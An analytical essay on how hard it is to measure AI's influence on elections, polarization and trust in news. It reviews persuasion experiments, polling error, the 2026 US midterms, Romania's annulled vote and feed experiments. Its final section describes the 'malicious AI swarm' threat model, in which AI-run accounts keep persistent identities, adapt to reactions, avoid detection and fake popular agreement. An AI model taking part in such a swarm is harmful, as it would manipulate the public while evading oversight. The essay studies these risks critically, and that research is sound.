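Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, leaving no prompts for a company to find. OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" emphasize using Chinese models this way. American companies therefore mainly see operators who chose an American service despite the risk of exposure, and these may be the less careful ones.

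In principle, the overlap between companies' lists could be used to estimate how many operations they miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one company had found 20 operations, another had found 10, and two were on both lists, the same method would give a total of 20 × 10 ÷ 2 = 100.

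The method would need the companies to find operations independently, but here they share intelligence, which increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total too small. Operators who use only one company's model reduce the overlap and make the estimate too large. The companies would also have to publish everything they found, including the dull cases.

Self-reporting also creates conflicts of interest. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, and related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centers and in discrediting the claim about user data. Its findings about impact were modest, since it rated the activity Category One and found no sign that it had shifted public opinion. But a reader could still conclude that complaints about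 electricity bills are mainly Chinese propaganda, even though OpenAI says in the report that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns.

Operators have the opposite reason to mislead, since people who report to a boss tend to make their work sound successful. Staff of the Russian and Iranian operations used ChatGPT to write internal reports, in which they claimed that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded. OpenAI's ratings of these campaigns' impact are more reliable than the operators' accounts because OpenAI looked for outside evidence.

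### Joining traces to opinions

Even a complete and accurate count of views would not measure persuasion. Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, concluded that operations can measurably affect beliefs and behavior, but that research had not yet answered policymakers' most pressing questions. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) treats platform metrics as intermediate variables, useful only if they help estimate what people would have done without the operation. A better estimate requires knowing what particular people saw and what they thought before and afterwards.

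Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's 2016 campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans more than once during the election year and had access to their Twitter accounts. They used the list of accounts each person followed to work out which Internet Research Agency posts could have appeared in that person's feed. They then compared changes in views and voting between people with more exposure and people with less.

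One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who strongly identified as Republicans. Users saw far more content from ordinary news media and politicians than from the influence operation. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting behavior.

This is much better evidence than a view count because it compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones. It also shows how misleading a large view count can be. A million views would be worrying if they were spread over a million undecided voters, but might change very few votes if they were concentrated among committed supporters of one party. A right-wing account spread the Talarico video, so its audience may also have leaned heavily to one side, though nobody has published the data to check.

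The finding of no relationship is less decisive. People were not randomly assigned to see the posts, so those who saw them may have differed from the others in ways the surveys missed. The most heavily exposed one percent of the 1,500 amounts to only 15 people, too few to reveal a moderate effect on that group. People also may not have read every post in their feeds, and counting unread posts as exposure tends to hide real effects.

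The study covered only Twitter, but the Internet Research Agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram, and Russian hackers separately stole and leaked Democratic emails. A comparison based on who saw the posts also could not detect an effect that reached everyone through the news, including people who never used Twitter.

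## Why effects on election results are hard to estimate

Nobody has a credible estimate of how many votes AI has changed in a real election. The 2024 and 2026 election results make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, enough to decide a close race.

### One result and nothing to compare it with

To measure how AI affected an election's result, researchers would need the result of the same election without AI. Television advertising poses the same problem. As The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* points out, nobody can run a campaign twice, once for real and once as a control group, and no candidate will stop advertising to find out whether the ads work.

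Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a faked audio clip spread widely online. It made the pro-European candidate appear to be rigging the vote. A pro-Russian candidate then won. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of AI's role in elections, Simon and Altay (2025) doubt that the clip explains the result. They point to distrust of institutions and pro-Russian sentiment, which could explain both why the clip spread and why that candidate won. This is plausible, but the clip may still have moved some votes, and no one can observe how Slovakia would have voted without it. More generally, AI enters processes that are already complex, so it is hard to trace a change in the outcome back to AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

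Comparing contests where campaigns used AI with contests where they did not can be misleading, because campaigns put their effort where they expect a close race or fear a defeat. Suppose an AI tool adds 1 point to a candidate's margin, and campaigns buy it only where they trail by 5. Those candidates would lose by 4 on average, while candidates who felt safe without the tool would mostly win, so the comparison would make the tool look harmful even though it helped.

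Opponents also respond to each other's use of AI. If one side's AI texts prompt the other side to send out more canvassers, the election result reflects both efforts, and the texts may appear to have no effect even if they work.

### How many contests a test would need

Random assignment would solve the targeting problem. If a party randomly chose which of its candidates got an AI tool, the difference in average margin between contests with the tool and contests without it would estimate the tool's effect.

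The number of contests needed depends on how much results vary for other reasons. Assume that, after researchers account for past results and everything else they know in advance, margins still vary between contests with an SD of 4 points. The 4 is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the true figure differs between types of election. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. The formula is:

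contests in each group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ effect)²

To detect a shift of 0.5 points, the party would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 ÷ 0.5)², or about 1,000 contests in each group. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. The 2 accounts for the effect of chance on both groups' averages.

| Effect on the margin | Contests per group if the SD is 2 points | If it is 4 points | If it is 6 points |
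|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 251 | 1,004 | 2,258 |
| 1 point | 63 | 251 | 565 |
| 2 points | 16 | 63 | 142 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many contests. The US House of Representatives has only 435 districts, so a party that randomly assigned an AI persuasion tool across all of them could reliably detect an effect no smaller than about 1.1 points. Reaching 2,000 contests would take five House elections, and the models would change many times before the experiment ended. A party that believed its tool worked would also be reluctant to withhold it from half its candidates.

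A half-point change in the margin is still worth worrying about. One voter in 400 switching sides would produce it, because each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million, a margin of less than a hundredth of a point.

Researchers can get larger samples by randomizing people instead of contests, but individual votes vary more than election results do. When support is evenly split, a yes/no answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so detecting a half-point rise in support would take about 157,000 people in each group. If people's earlier answers explained 80% of the variation, about 31,000 in each group would be enough. Because ballots are secret, researchers would also have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted.

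Precincts are a useful compromise because officials publish their vote counts. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which precincts would receive digital ads, which appeared more than 1.1 million times in total. They found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share and estimated it fairly precisely. An AI campaign could run the same test, although conversations between neighbors in different precincts would blur the comparison.

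### Advertisers have the same problem

Persuasion is hard to measure even for retailers, who can record every purchase and repeat a test next month, and it should be harder for campaigns. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 field experiments with US retailers and brokerages and found that large experiments usually reveal little about whether advertising pays. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit.

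An ad costs very little per person, but individual spending varies widely. The SD of individual sales was often ten times the average. In a hypothetical case, customers spend $10 on average with an SD of $100, and an ad costs 10 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of every extra dollar as profit, the ad breaks even when it adds 20 cents of sales per person. Detecting that increase would require 3.9 million people in each group, based on the formula above.

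An effect can matter even if it is too small to measure. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao note that a small effect on a noisy outcome can make an ad profitable. Small effects can matter even more in elections, because a candidate who wins by a handful of votes gets the same office as one who wins by a landslide. Failing to detect an effect is therefore poor evidence that it didn't matter.

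### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Estimates can start from decades of research on campaigns without AI. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average ad moved a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effects were small regardless of who sent the ad or who watched it. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock adds that effects of this size could still decide a close election. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study had an effect of 0.363 points, about seven times as large, though on policies rather than presidential candidates.

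Those participants watched the ads in a survey. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) studied real campaigns contacting real voters. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, mostly on door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate is that this contact has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They extend that guess to television and online advertising, but with less evidence.

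When campaigns contacted voters many months before an election, researchers who measured the effect immediately often found a positive one, but it faded before election day. Close to the vote, the same methods usually had no effect. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by then voters have heard the arguments from the news and can rely on the party label. They found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label separates the options.

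This helps reconcile the zero estimate with the chatbot experiments. Lin and colleagues held their American conversations about two months before the vote and measured the 3.9-point shift immediately afterwards. Those conversations are more like the early contacts that seem to work and then fade than like a conversation in the last week of October. A third of the effect may have lasted a month, but nobody knows how much was left on election day. For a general election, an estimate of AI's effect should therefore start close to zero, well below 3.9 points. AI is more likely to change votes on a local ballot measure that few people have heard of.

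An average effect of zero can also hide groups of voters who were persuaded. Working America, the canvassing organization that partnered with Kalla and Broockman, ran experiments early in the campaign to find such groups, then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. These experiments require many conversations, which AI makes cheaper. If AI changes election results, it may do so partly by helping campaigns find voters they can persuade, and an experiment on random volunteers would not measure that effect.

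Other political scientists are less willing to conclude that the effect is zero. Hewitt et al. (2024) describe recent research in which advertising has small effects on each person that can add up to a meaningful effect in competitive elections. The two views are compatible if the true effect of one contact is slightly above zero but too small for 49 experiments to distinguish from zero.

Kalla and Broockman's results also can't be explained away by rival campaigns canceling each other out. Most of these experiments randomized individuals, and an opponent who doesn't know who is in which group can't respond only to the people who were contacted. The experiments therefore isolate the direct effect of the contact. But they leave out any response by opponents or the press to the campaign as a whole, which an estimate of AI's effect on an election should also include.

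### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the US midterms of November 2026. According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If those ads had changed minds, they should have produced a late swing toward Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls understated Democrats by about four points in key races.

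The gap between the final polls and the result comes from both shifts among voters after the polls and errors in the polls themselves. Tadepalli's argument works only if the polling error is small, and it often isn't. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who noted that polls underestimated Donald Trump by about three points on average in both 2016 and 2024. Stevenson (2026) calculated in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* that five pollsters missed the final margin by averages of 2.10 to 7.15 points in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups in 2026.

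Pollsters also have an explanation for the 2026 miss other than late persuasion. The polls gave Democrats a nine-point lead in the national House vote, but Democrats won it by about 14 points. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) attributes most of the difference to turnout models, the methods pollsters use to guess which of the people they interview will vote.

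Suppose that the polls' average error varies from one election to the next with an SD of 3 points, in either direction. This is another assumption, though it fits the misses of 2016 and 2024. By a rough calculation, a four-point miss would then imply a late swing of 4 points toward Democrats, give or take about 6, which ranges from 10 points toward Democrats to 2 points toward Republicans. With an SD of 4, the range would extend to about 4 points toward Republicans.

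A late 10-point boost from AI ads is therefore very unlikely, because without it the polls would have understated Democrats by 14 points. A one-point boost could not be detected, because it would only mean that the polls' own error was five points instead of four.

Looking at more races helps less if polls in different states are wrong for the same reason. That is probably the case in Stevenson's comparison, where every error of more than five points understated the Democrat's support, so six races may provide little more information than one.

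Comparing the final polls with the result also leaves out most of the campaign. By September 4, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified just under $80 million of spending on AI-made ads (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). If those ads had changed anyone's mind by October, the final polls would already have included the change, so it would not appear as a gap between the polls and the result.

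The AI ads also ran alongside other advertising. *2026 Elections* reports that in the two weeks from September 28, advertisers supporting Republican Senate candidates spent $267 million on ads of all kinds, compared with $196 million for Democrats. Republicans also had to defend an unpopular president. They might have lost by more without the AI ads, or by less if they had spent the money on something else.

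The $187 million was also only about 6% of political ad spending up to August 9, which was almost $3 billion according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). It is a smaller share of the final total, although the project's count of AI ads is a minimum. Without AI, campaigns would presumably have spent most of this money on ordinary ads, so AI's contribution is only the difference between an AI-made ad and the ad it replaced.

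### An AI-made ad is not a conversation

Even a perfect measurement of those ads would reveal little about the chatbots in the persuasion experiments. The Wesleyan Media Project identifies AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for artificial visuals, so the label describes how an ad was made. The viewer still gets a short video and can't raise an objection or ask for evidence. The ads should therefore be compared with the small effect of ordinary advertising rather than the 9 to 13 points that a conversation moves people on a policy.

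AI ads may even do worse than ordinary ones. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered real remarks with some of the wording changed. (This ad was separate from the fake accuser's video that researchers linked to Russia.) In Axios's *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said that Paxton risked getting caught up in a wider backlash against AI and might have done better to present the quotes on their own.

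Campaigns held AI conversations with voters in 2026, mostly by text message. Only 1–2% of voters replied, so these conversations could have moved the overall result by no more than a fraction of a point, far too little to detect given the polls' errors. Tadepalli is therefore right that AI did not transform the midterms, but the election results can't show how persuasive the conversations were for the few people who had them.

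Chatbots that people consult on their own are even harder to study this way. They are available in every district and to supporters of both parties, so researchers have no places without them to compare against. If chatbots moved the vote one point toward one party nationwide, the shift would look like an ordinary change in public opinion.

### The 2024 elections

Simon and Altay reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population could vote. Most of the deepfake counts they collected were low, though many commentators had expected far more.

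| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | Less than 1% |
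| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
| EU and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in both elections | 11 cases |

These figures make it unlikely that fake AI content decided many elections, because content that hardly circulated can't have persuaded many people. But they don't cover everything AI might have done. Fact-checkers can miss AI-written text, which often shows no sign that AI wrote it, and they have no reason to flag AI arguments that are accurate. A small share of items can also draw a large share of the audience.

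Simon and Altay cite two experiments on political ads. In one, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. In the other, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. Both experiments compared randomly assigned groups, so they are better evidence about votes than a count of deepfakes, but neither tested chatbots.

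They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. They argue partly that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the polls would have been off. This argument has the same weakness as Tadepalli's. The polls did underestimate Trump in 2024, but by about as much as in 2016, when nobody had a modern chatbot. The similarity suggests an ordinary polling error, but it doesn't rule out an AI effect of a point or less.

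Researchers who object to confident verdicts mostly cite inadequate data. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes how a group at New York University built an archive of AI political content, partly with help from political consultants, because there were no reliable records of campaigns' own use. The group especially wanted material from lesser-known races, where some researchers expected AI to have more influence. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion works better when voters have less information. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later.

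The better reply is that the review describes a technology that people were not yet using much. Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. Chatbots have since become more persuasive and more popular, so low exposure in 2024 is weak evidence about 2028. But none of these replies identifies a case in which AI changed a result, and the burden of proof should stay with anyone who claims it did.

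### Romania annuls a vote

Judges sometimes have to rule on an election within days, whether or not anyone can estimate how many votes changed. On November 24, 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on December 2. The authorities declassified intelligence reports on the campaign on December 4, and the court unanimously annulled the entire election on December 6.

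The court's reasons concerned what the campaign had done. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, lists them:

- Promotional material for one candidate lacked the labels that electoral law requires.
- Someone had misused social media algorithms to promote him, and the platforms had given him preferential treatment.
- He had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence reports.
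- The campaign had used digital technologies and AI in ways that were not transparent.

The court concluded that this conduct had distorted the will of the voters, but it did not estimate how many voted differently because of it. It also did not separate the effect of AI from the effects of undeclared money or ordinary social media promotion. The annulment is therefore not evidence that AI changed the result.

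The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, then examined when a court may cancel an election. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) explains why campaign violations are harder to judge than errors in the count. If officials lose 500 ballots and the winner leads by 2,000 votes, the lost ballots can't have changed the winner. Nobody can make the same comparison for an unlabeled video, because nobody can count the votes it changed.

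Countries deal with this uncertainty differently. According to the Venice Commission, judges in Norway and Romania must find it more likely than not that the violations affected the result, while in Estonia, Mexico, South Korea and Serbia a possible effect can be enough. The commission recommends a high threshold, with "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but considers requiring proof of an actual effect too strict. It also says courts must identify the violations precisely and not rely on classified intelligence alone.

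This is a sensible response to the measurement problem. If courts demanded a reliable count of changed votes, no campaign violation could lead to an annulment, and the rules on money and transparency would be much weaker. Those rules also protect voters' freedom to decide without covert interference, which a campaign can violate without changing any votes. But the lower standard lets judges throw out millions of valid votes over conduct that may have made little difference. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), published the day after the ruling, called the decision extreme and deeply concerning. The commission declined to judge the Romanian case itself, but according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, the court had mostly breached the commission's principles.

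The repeat election did not provide the missing comparison either. As the commission observes, a repeat election always takes place under changed circumstances. Romania's electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 election, so its results could not show how many people would have voted for him after a lawful campaign.

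## Polarization and trust in institutions

Researchers measure polarization and trust by asking people how they feel about their political opponents and how far they believe the news, because there is no official count as there is in an election. Experiments show that a changed social media feed or a short chat with a bot can shift feelings toward the other party by a few points out of 100. Readers also trust the news slightly less after being reminded how convincing AI fakes are. Nobody can yet use these results to estimate the effect on a whole country.

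### Thermometers and trust surveys

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. People rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the measure is the rating of their own side minus the rating of the other. Someone who rates their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap in the US has widened by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades.

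The thermometer gap, the difference between how warmly people rate their own side and their opponents, can narrow because people like their opponents more or because they like their own side less. Both count as less polarization. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) had 1,983 Americans chat with a bot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue. The comparison group talked to a bot from their own party that agreed with them. A bot from the other party that agreed narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mainly because people warmed to their opponents. A bot from their own party that disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled toward their own side.

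Thermometer ratings also don't show what people would do to their opponents. Stray and colleagues reduced polarization without detectably changing support for partisan violence. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether disliking the other party weakens people's commitment to democratic rules.

Trust surveys are cruder because a single answer covers every outlet, good or bad. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* reports the share of Americans who have at least a fair amount of confidence that the press and broadcasters cover the news completely, correctly and without bias. A fall in that share could mean that people have become cynical about everything or that they have noticed real failings. A reader who stops believing a site that invents stories is better off. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons about generative AI, looks at whether people can tell genuine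 news from false. That ability is closer to what matters, but pollsters have no decades-long record of it.

Polarization and trust in institutions need separate estimates because one can change without the other. A voter may lose faith in newspapers without coming to dislike the other party more. Trust in the news, in courts and in other people can also change independently. The experiments on AI fakes described below measured trust in the media, so they provide little evidence about trust in courts or election officials.

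### What feed experiments have isolated

Much of the best evidence on technology and polarization comes from social media feeds, because researchers have randomized what thousands of people see there. Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one experiment, they replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). In another, they removed reshared posts, which reduced the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. Neither change significantly affected polarization, as Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds* also reports.

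*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from CSMaP, a New York University research center involved in the project, concluded that the platforms' algorithms strongly shape what people see but that changing them did not sway participants' political attitudes. Garcia's commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (2023), took the results as a sign that changes to news feeds can do little to depolarize people.

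That conclusion now looks too broad. A newest-first feed changes many things at once. According to Engadget, it showed people less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and these changes could have offset each other. Later experiments changed feeds in other ways.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of the change | Effect on feelings toward the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
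| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | About 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X made less visible | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X made more visible | 7 days | 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
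| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 points narrower |

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues directly varied how much hostile political content people saw on X. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension then moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The 1,256 participants rated the other party again the day after the experiment ended.

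Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so probably few of them gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to twice the estimate. A survey on the following day also can't show how long the effect lasted.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people during and after the 2024 election. Their five rankings used language models to pick out constructive posts, add news from reliable outlets or replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. On average across the five rankings, the study's index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. This effect is very small, but the browser extension worked only on desktop, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. Trust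 in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The study measured many outcomes, so a single result at the usual significance threshold could be due to chance.

Experiments that only remove an algorithm may miss its effects on political opinion. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD toward conservative positions. Switching the algorithm off for existing users had no comparable effect, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterward.

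The same could happen with chatbots. If researchers took chatbots away from regular users for eight weeks and found no change in their politics, the chatbots might still have changed those users' views earlier. A cleaner test would give chatbots to people who had never used one, but such people are becoming rare and probably differ from everyone else.

### Calling true stories fake

A politician caught in a real scandal can say that the evidence is fake. That excuse should become more believable as people worry more about fakes. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

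*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician who was no longer active. Some then read a made-up statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and another blamed political opponents.

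When the scandal was reported in writing, two statements calling the story fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, compared with no response. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32% to 34% opposed one who called the story fake. The statements also raised support among people from the other party. When the scandal was shown on video, they failed to raise support in three of the four tests. In the fourth, from November 2022, a statement blaming opponents did raise support. Greater awareness of deepfakes might explain the change, since only 8% of participants said they had never heard of them, down from 22% in early 2021. But the midterm elections had also just taken place and may have made people more partisan.

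Realistic AI video was still rare in 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) returned to the question in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, using an experiment from early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech and told them of an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7 after a false claim that the clip was a deepfake, and about 3.0 after an apology.

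Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the excuse works against video after all. But they compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk, while Schiff and colleagues compared the excuse for video scandals with silence. Much of the 1.2-point difference could therefore reflect the harm of apologizing rather than a benefit of lying. A third group that saw the clip and no response would have separated these two effects.

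Neither team found that such lies reduce trust in the media generally. The null result from Schiff and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the German sample used by Grohmann and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 0.4 SD. In that sample, people who thought the real video was fake trusted the media less, but existing distrust may have made them more likely to believe the excuse.

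A trust survey could therefore miss the harm from the liar's dividend entirely, because voters may let a politician escape a true accusation while telling pollsters that they trust the news as much as before. Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain. They also warn that a politician who really is the victim of a deepfake, as James Talarico was in Texas, may gain little by denying that it is real.

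### Whether alarm about AI lowers trust

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in early 2025. About half of 17,199 readers took a quiz in which they had to identify the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs. The others had to identify where news photographs had been taken. Readers got 28% of the answers in the AI quiz right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

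The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD and lowered trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The average drop in trust was about 0.05 SD, although a 2025 abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* gives 0.1 SD. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by roughly 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Learning that they couldn't spot a fake was enough to lower readers' trust a little, even though nobody had deceived them about a news event.

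But the same readers then used the newspaper more, which a survey of trust alone would have missed. Their daily visits rose by about 2.5% over the next three days compared with the other group. After five months, the share still subscribed was about 1.2 percentage points higher than in the other group, which amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which fakes make every source less reliable but harm careful outlets least. In the model, readers trust a careful outlet less than before but need it more, because the alternatives have lost even more reliability.

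This is encouraging for a respected newspaper, but 94% of the participants already subscribed to it. People without a news source they trust might respond to the same quiz by reading less news. The effect on concern about misinformation also seems to fade, since a further survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference.

When Orchinik and Rand warned people that chatbots can have an agenda, the participants became harder to persuade but did not lose trust in AI generally. Telling people what to look out for may reduce trust less than showing them that they can't tell what is real, though nobody has compared the two kinds of warning directly.

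### Why the results don't add up to a society-wide effect

If a treatment also affects the control group, comparing the two groups doesn't show its full effect. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has an average thermometer gap of 40 points, and researchers give a random half of them a chatbot that widens its users' own gap by 2 points. The users then argue with their neighbors, and local politicians change how they campaign, which affects everyone in town equally.

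| Effect on everyone in town | Average gap among users | Average gap in the control group | Measured effect | Actual change in the town's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 40 | 2 | +1 |
| Hostility spreads and adds 3 points | 45 | 43 | 2 | +4 |
| A backlash against hostility removes 3 points | 39 | 37 | 2 | −2 |

The measured effect is 2 points every time, because subtracting one group from the other removes whatever reached both. In the last row, the town has become less polarized, yet the experiment suggests that the chatbot polarizes people. Comparing the town with its own past wouldn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because scandals and price rises also move the average. Researchers could randomize whole towns, which would capture the effect of arguments between neighbors, but not of changes in national news coverage or in how presidential candidates talk.

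Small experiments also leave out spillovers. Stray and colleagues' participants were too few and too scattered across a huge country to change how politicians write or what their friends share. Such effects could appear if a platform gave everyone the new ranking. Stray and colleagues expect them to reduce polarization further, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewards constructive posts. That is plausible, but their experiment can't test it, and politicians might also learn to exploit the ranking.

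Experiments can also be too short to detect a slow effect. If AI doubled the rate at which American polarization has been growing, it would add about 0.3 points in six months and 6 points in ten years. The six-month increase is a fifth of the 1.5-point change that Stray and colleagues reported from a study of 9,386 people, so even an experiment of that size would probably miss it. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, a member of the team that studied X's algorithm notes that researchers can rarely observe people for more than a few weeks, while the public has used algorithmic feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effects of such long exposure build up or level off.

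Removing a cause of polarization may not reveal its effect either. *The Structural Turn in Polarization Research* describes a formal model in which economic stress produces polarization that persists after the stress ends. If real polarization behaves like that, researchers could see no improvement after a country restricts AI and wrongly conclude that AI had never contributed.

Long-term polling is mostly evidence against blaming AI for the decline in trust. According to Gallup, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the news media in the 1970s. That share fell to 53% by 1997, 40% by 2020 and 28% by September 2025. ChatGPT was released two years after the 2020 poll, so about 30 of the roughly 42 points were lost before most people had heard of generative AI. The other 12 points were lost as generative AI spread, but the same period included a pandemic and two bitter presidential elections.

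International surveys don't isolate AI's contribution either. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% of people surveyed across 48 markets trusted the news in 2026. Trust fell in 29 of those markets and held steady or rose in the other 19, which suggests local causes matter a lot. Even if researchers could attribute part of the decline to AI, they would still have to separate the effect of fakes from the effect of hearing about fakes. The German quiz shows that the second effect exists, and news coverage of AI reaches far more people than any single deepfake.

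### The AI swarms argument

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, makes the most ambitious case for a society-wide danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older bots were easier to detect because they tended to post the same message at the same time.

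A swarm would work mainly by faking agreement. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so a thousand accounts that look independent could make a fringe view appear popular. Schroeder and colleagues connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a group's average judgment can be better than an expert's if its members judge independently.

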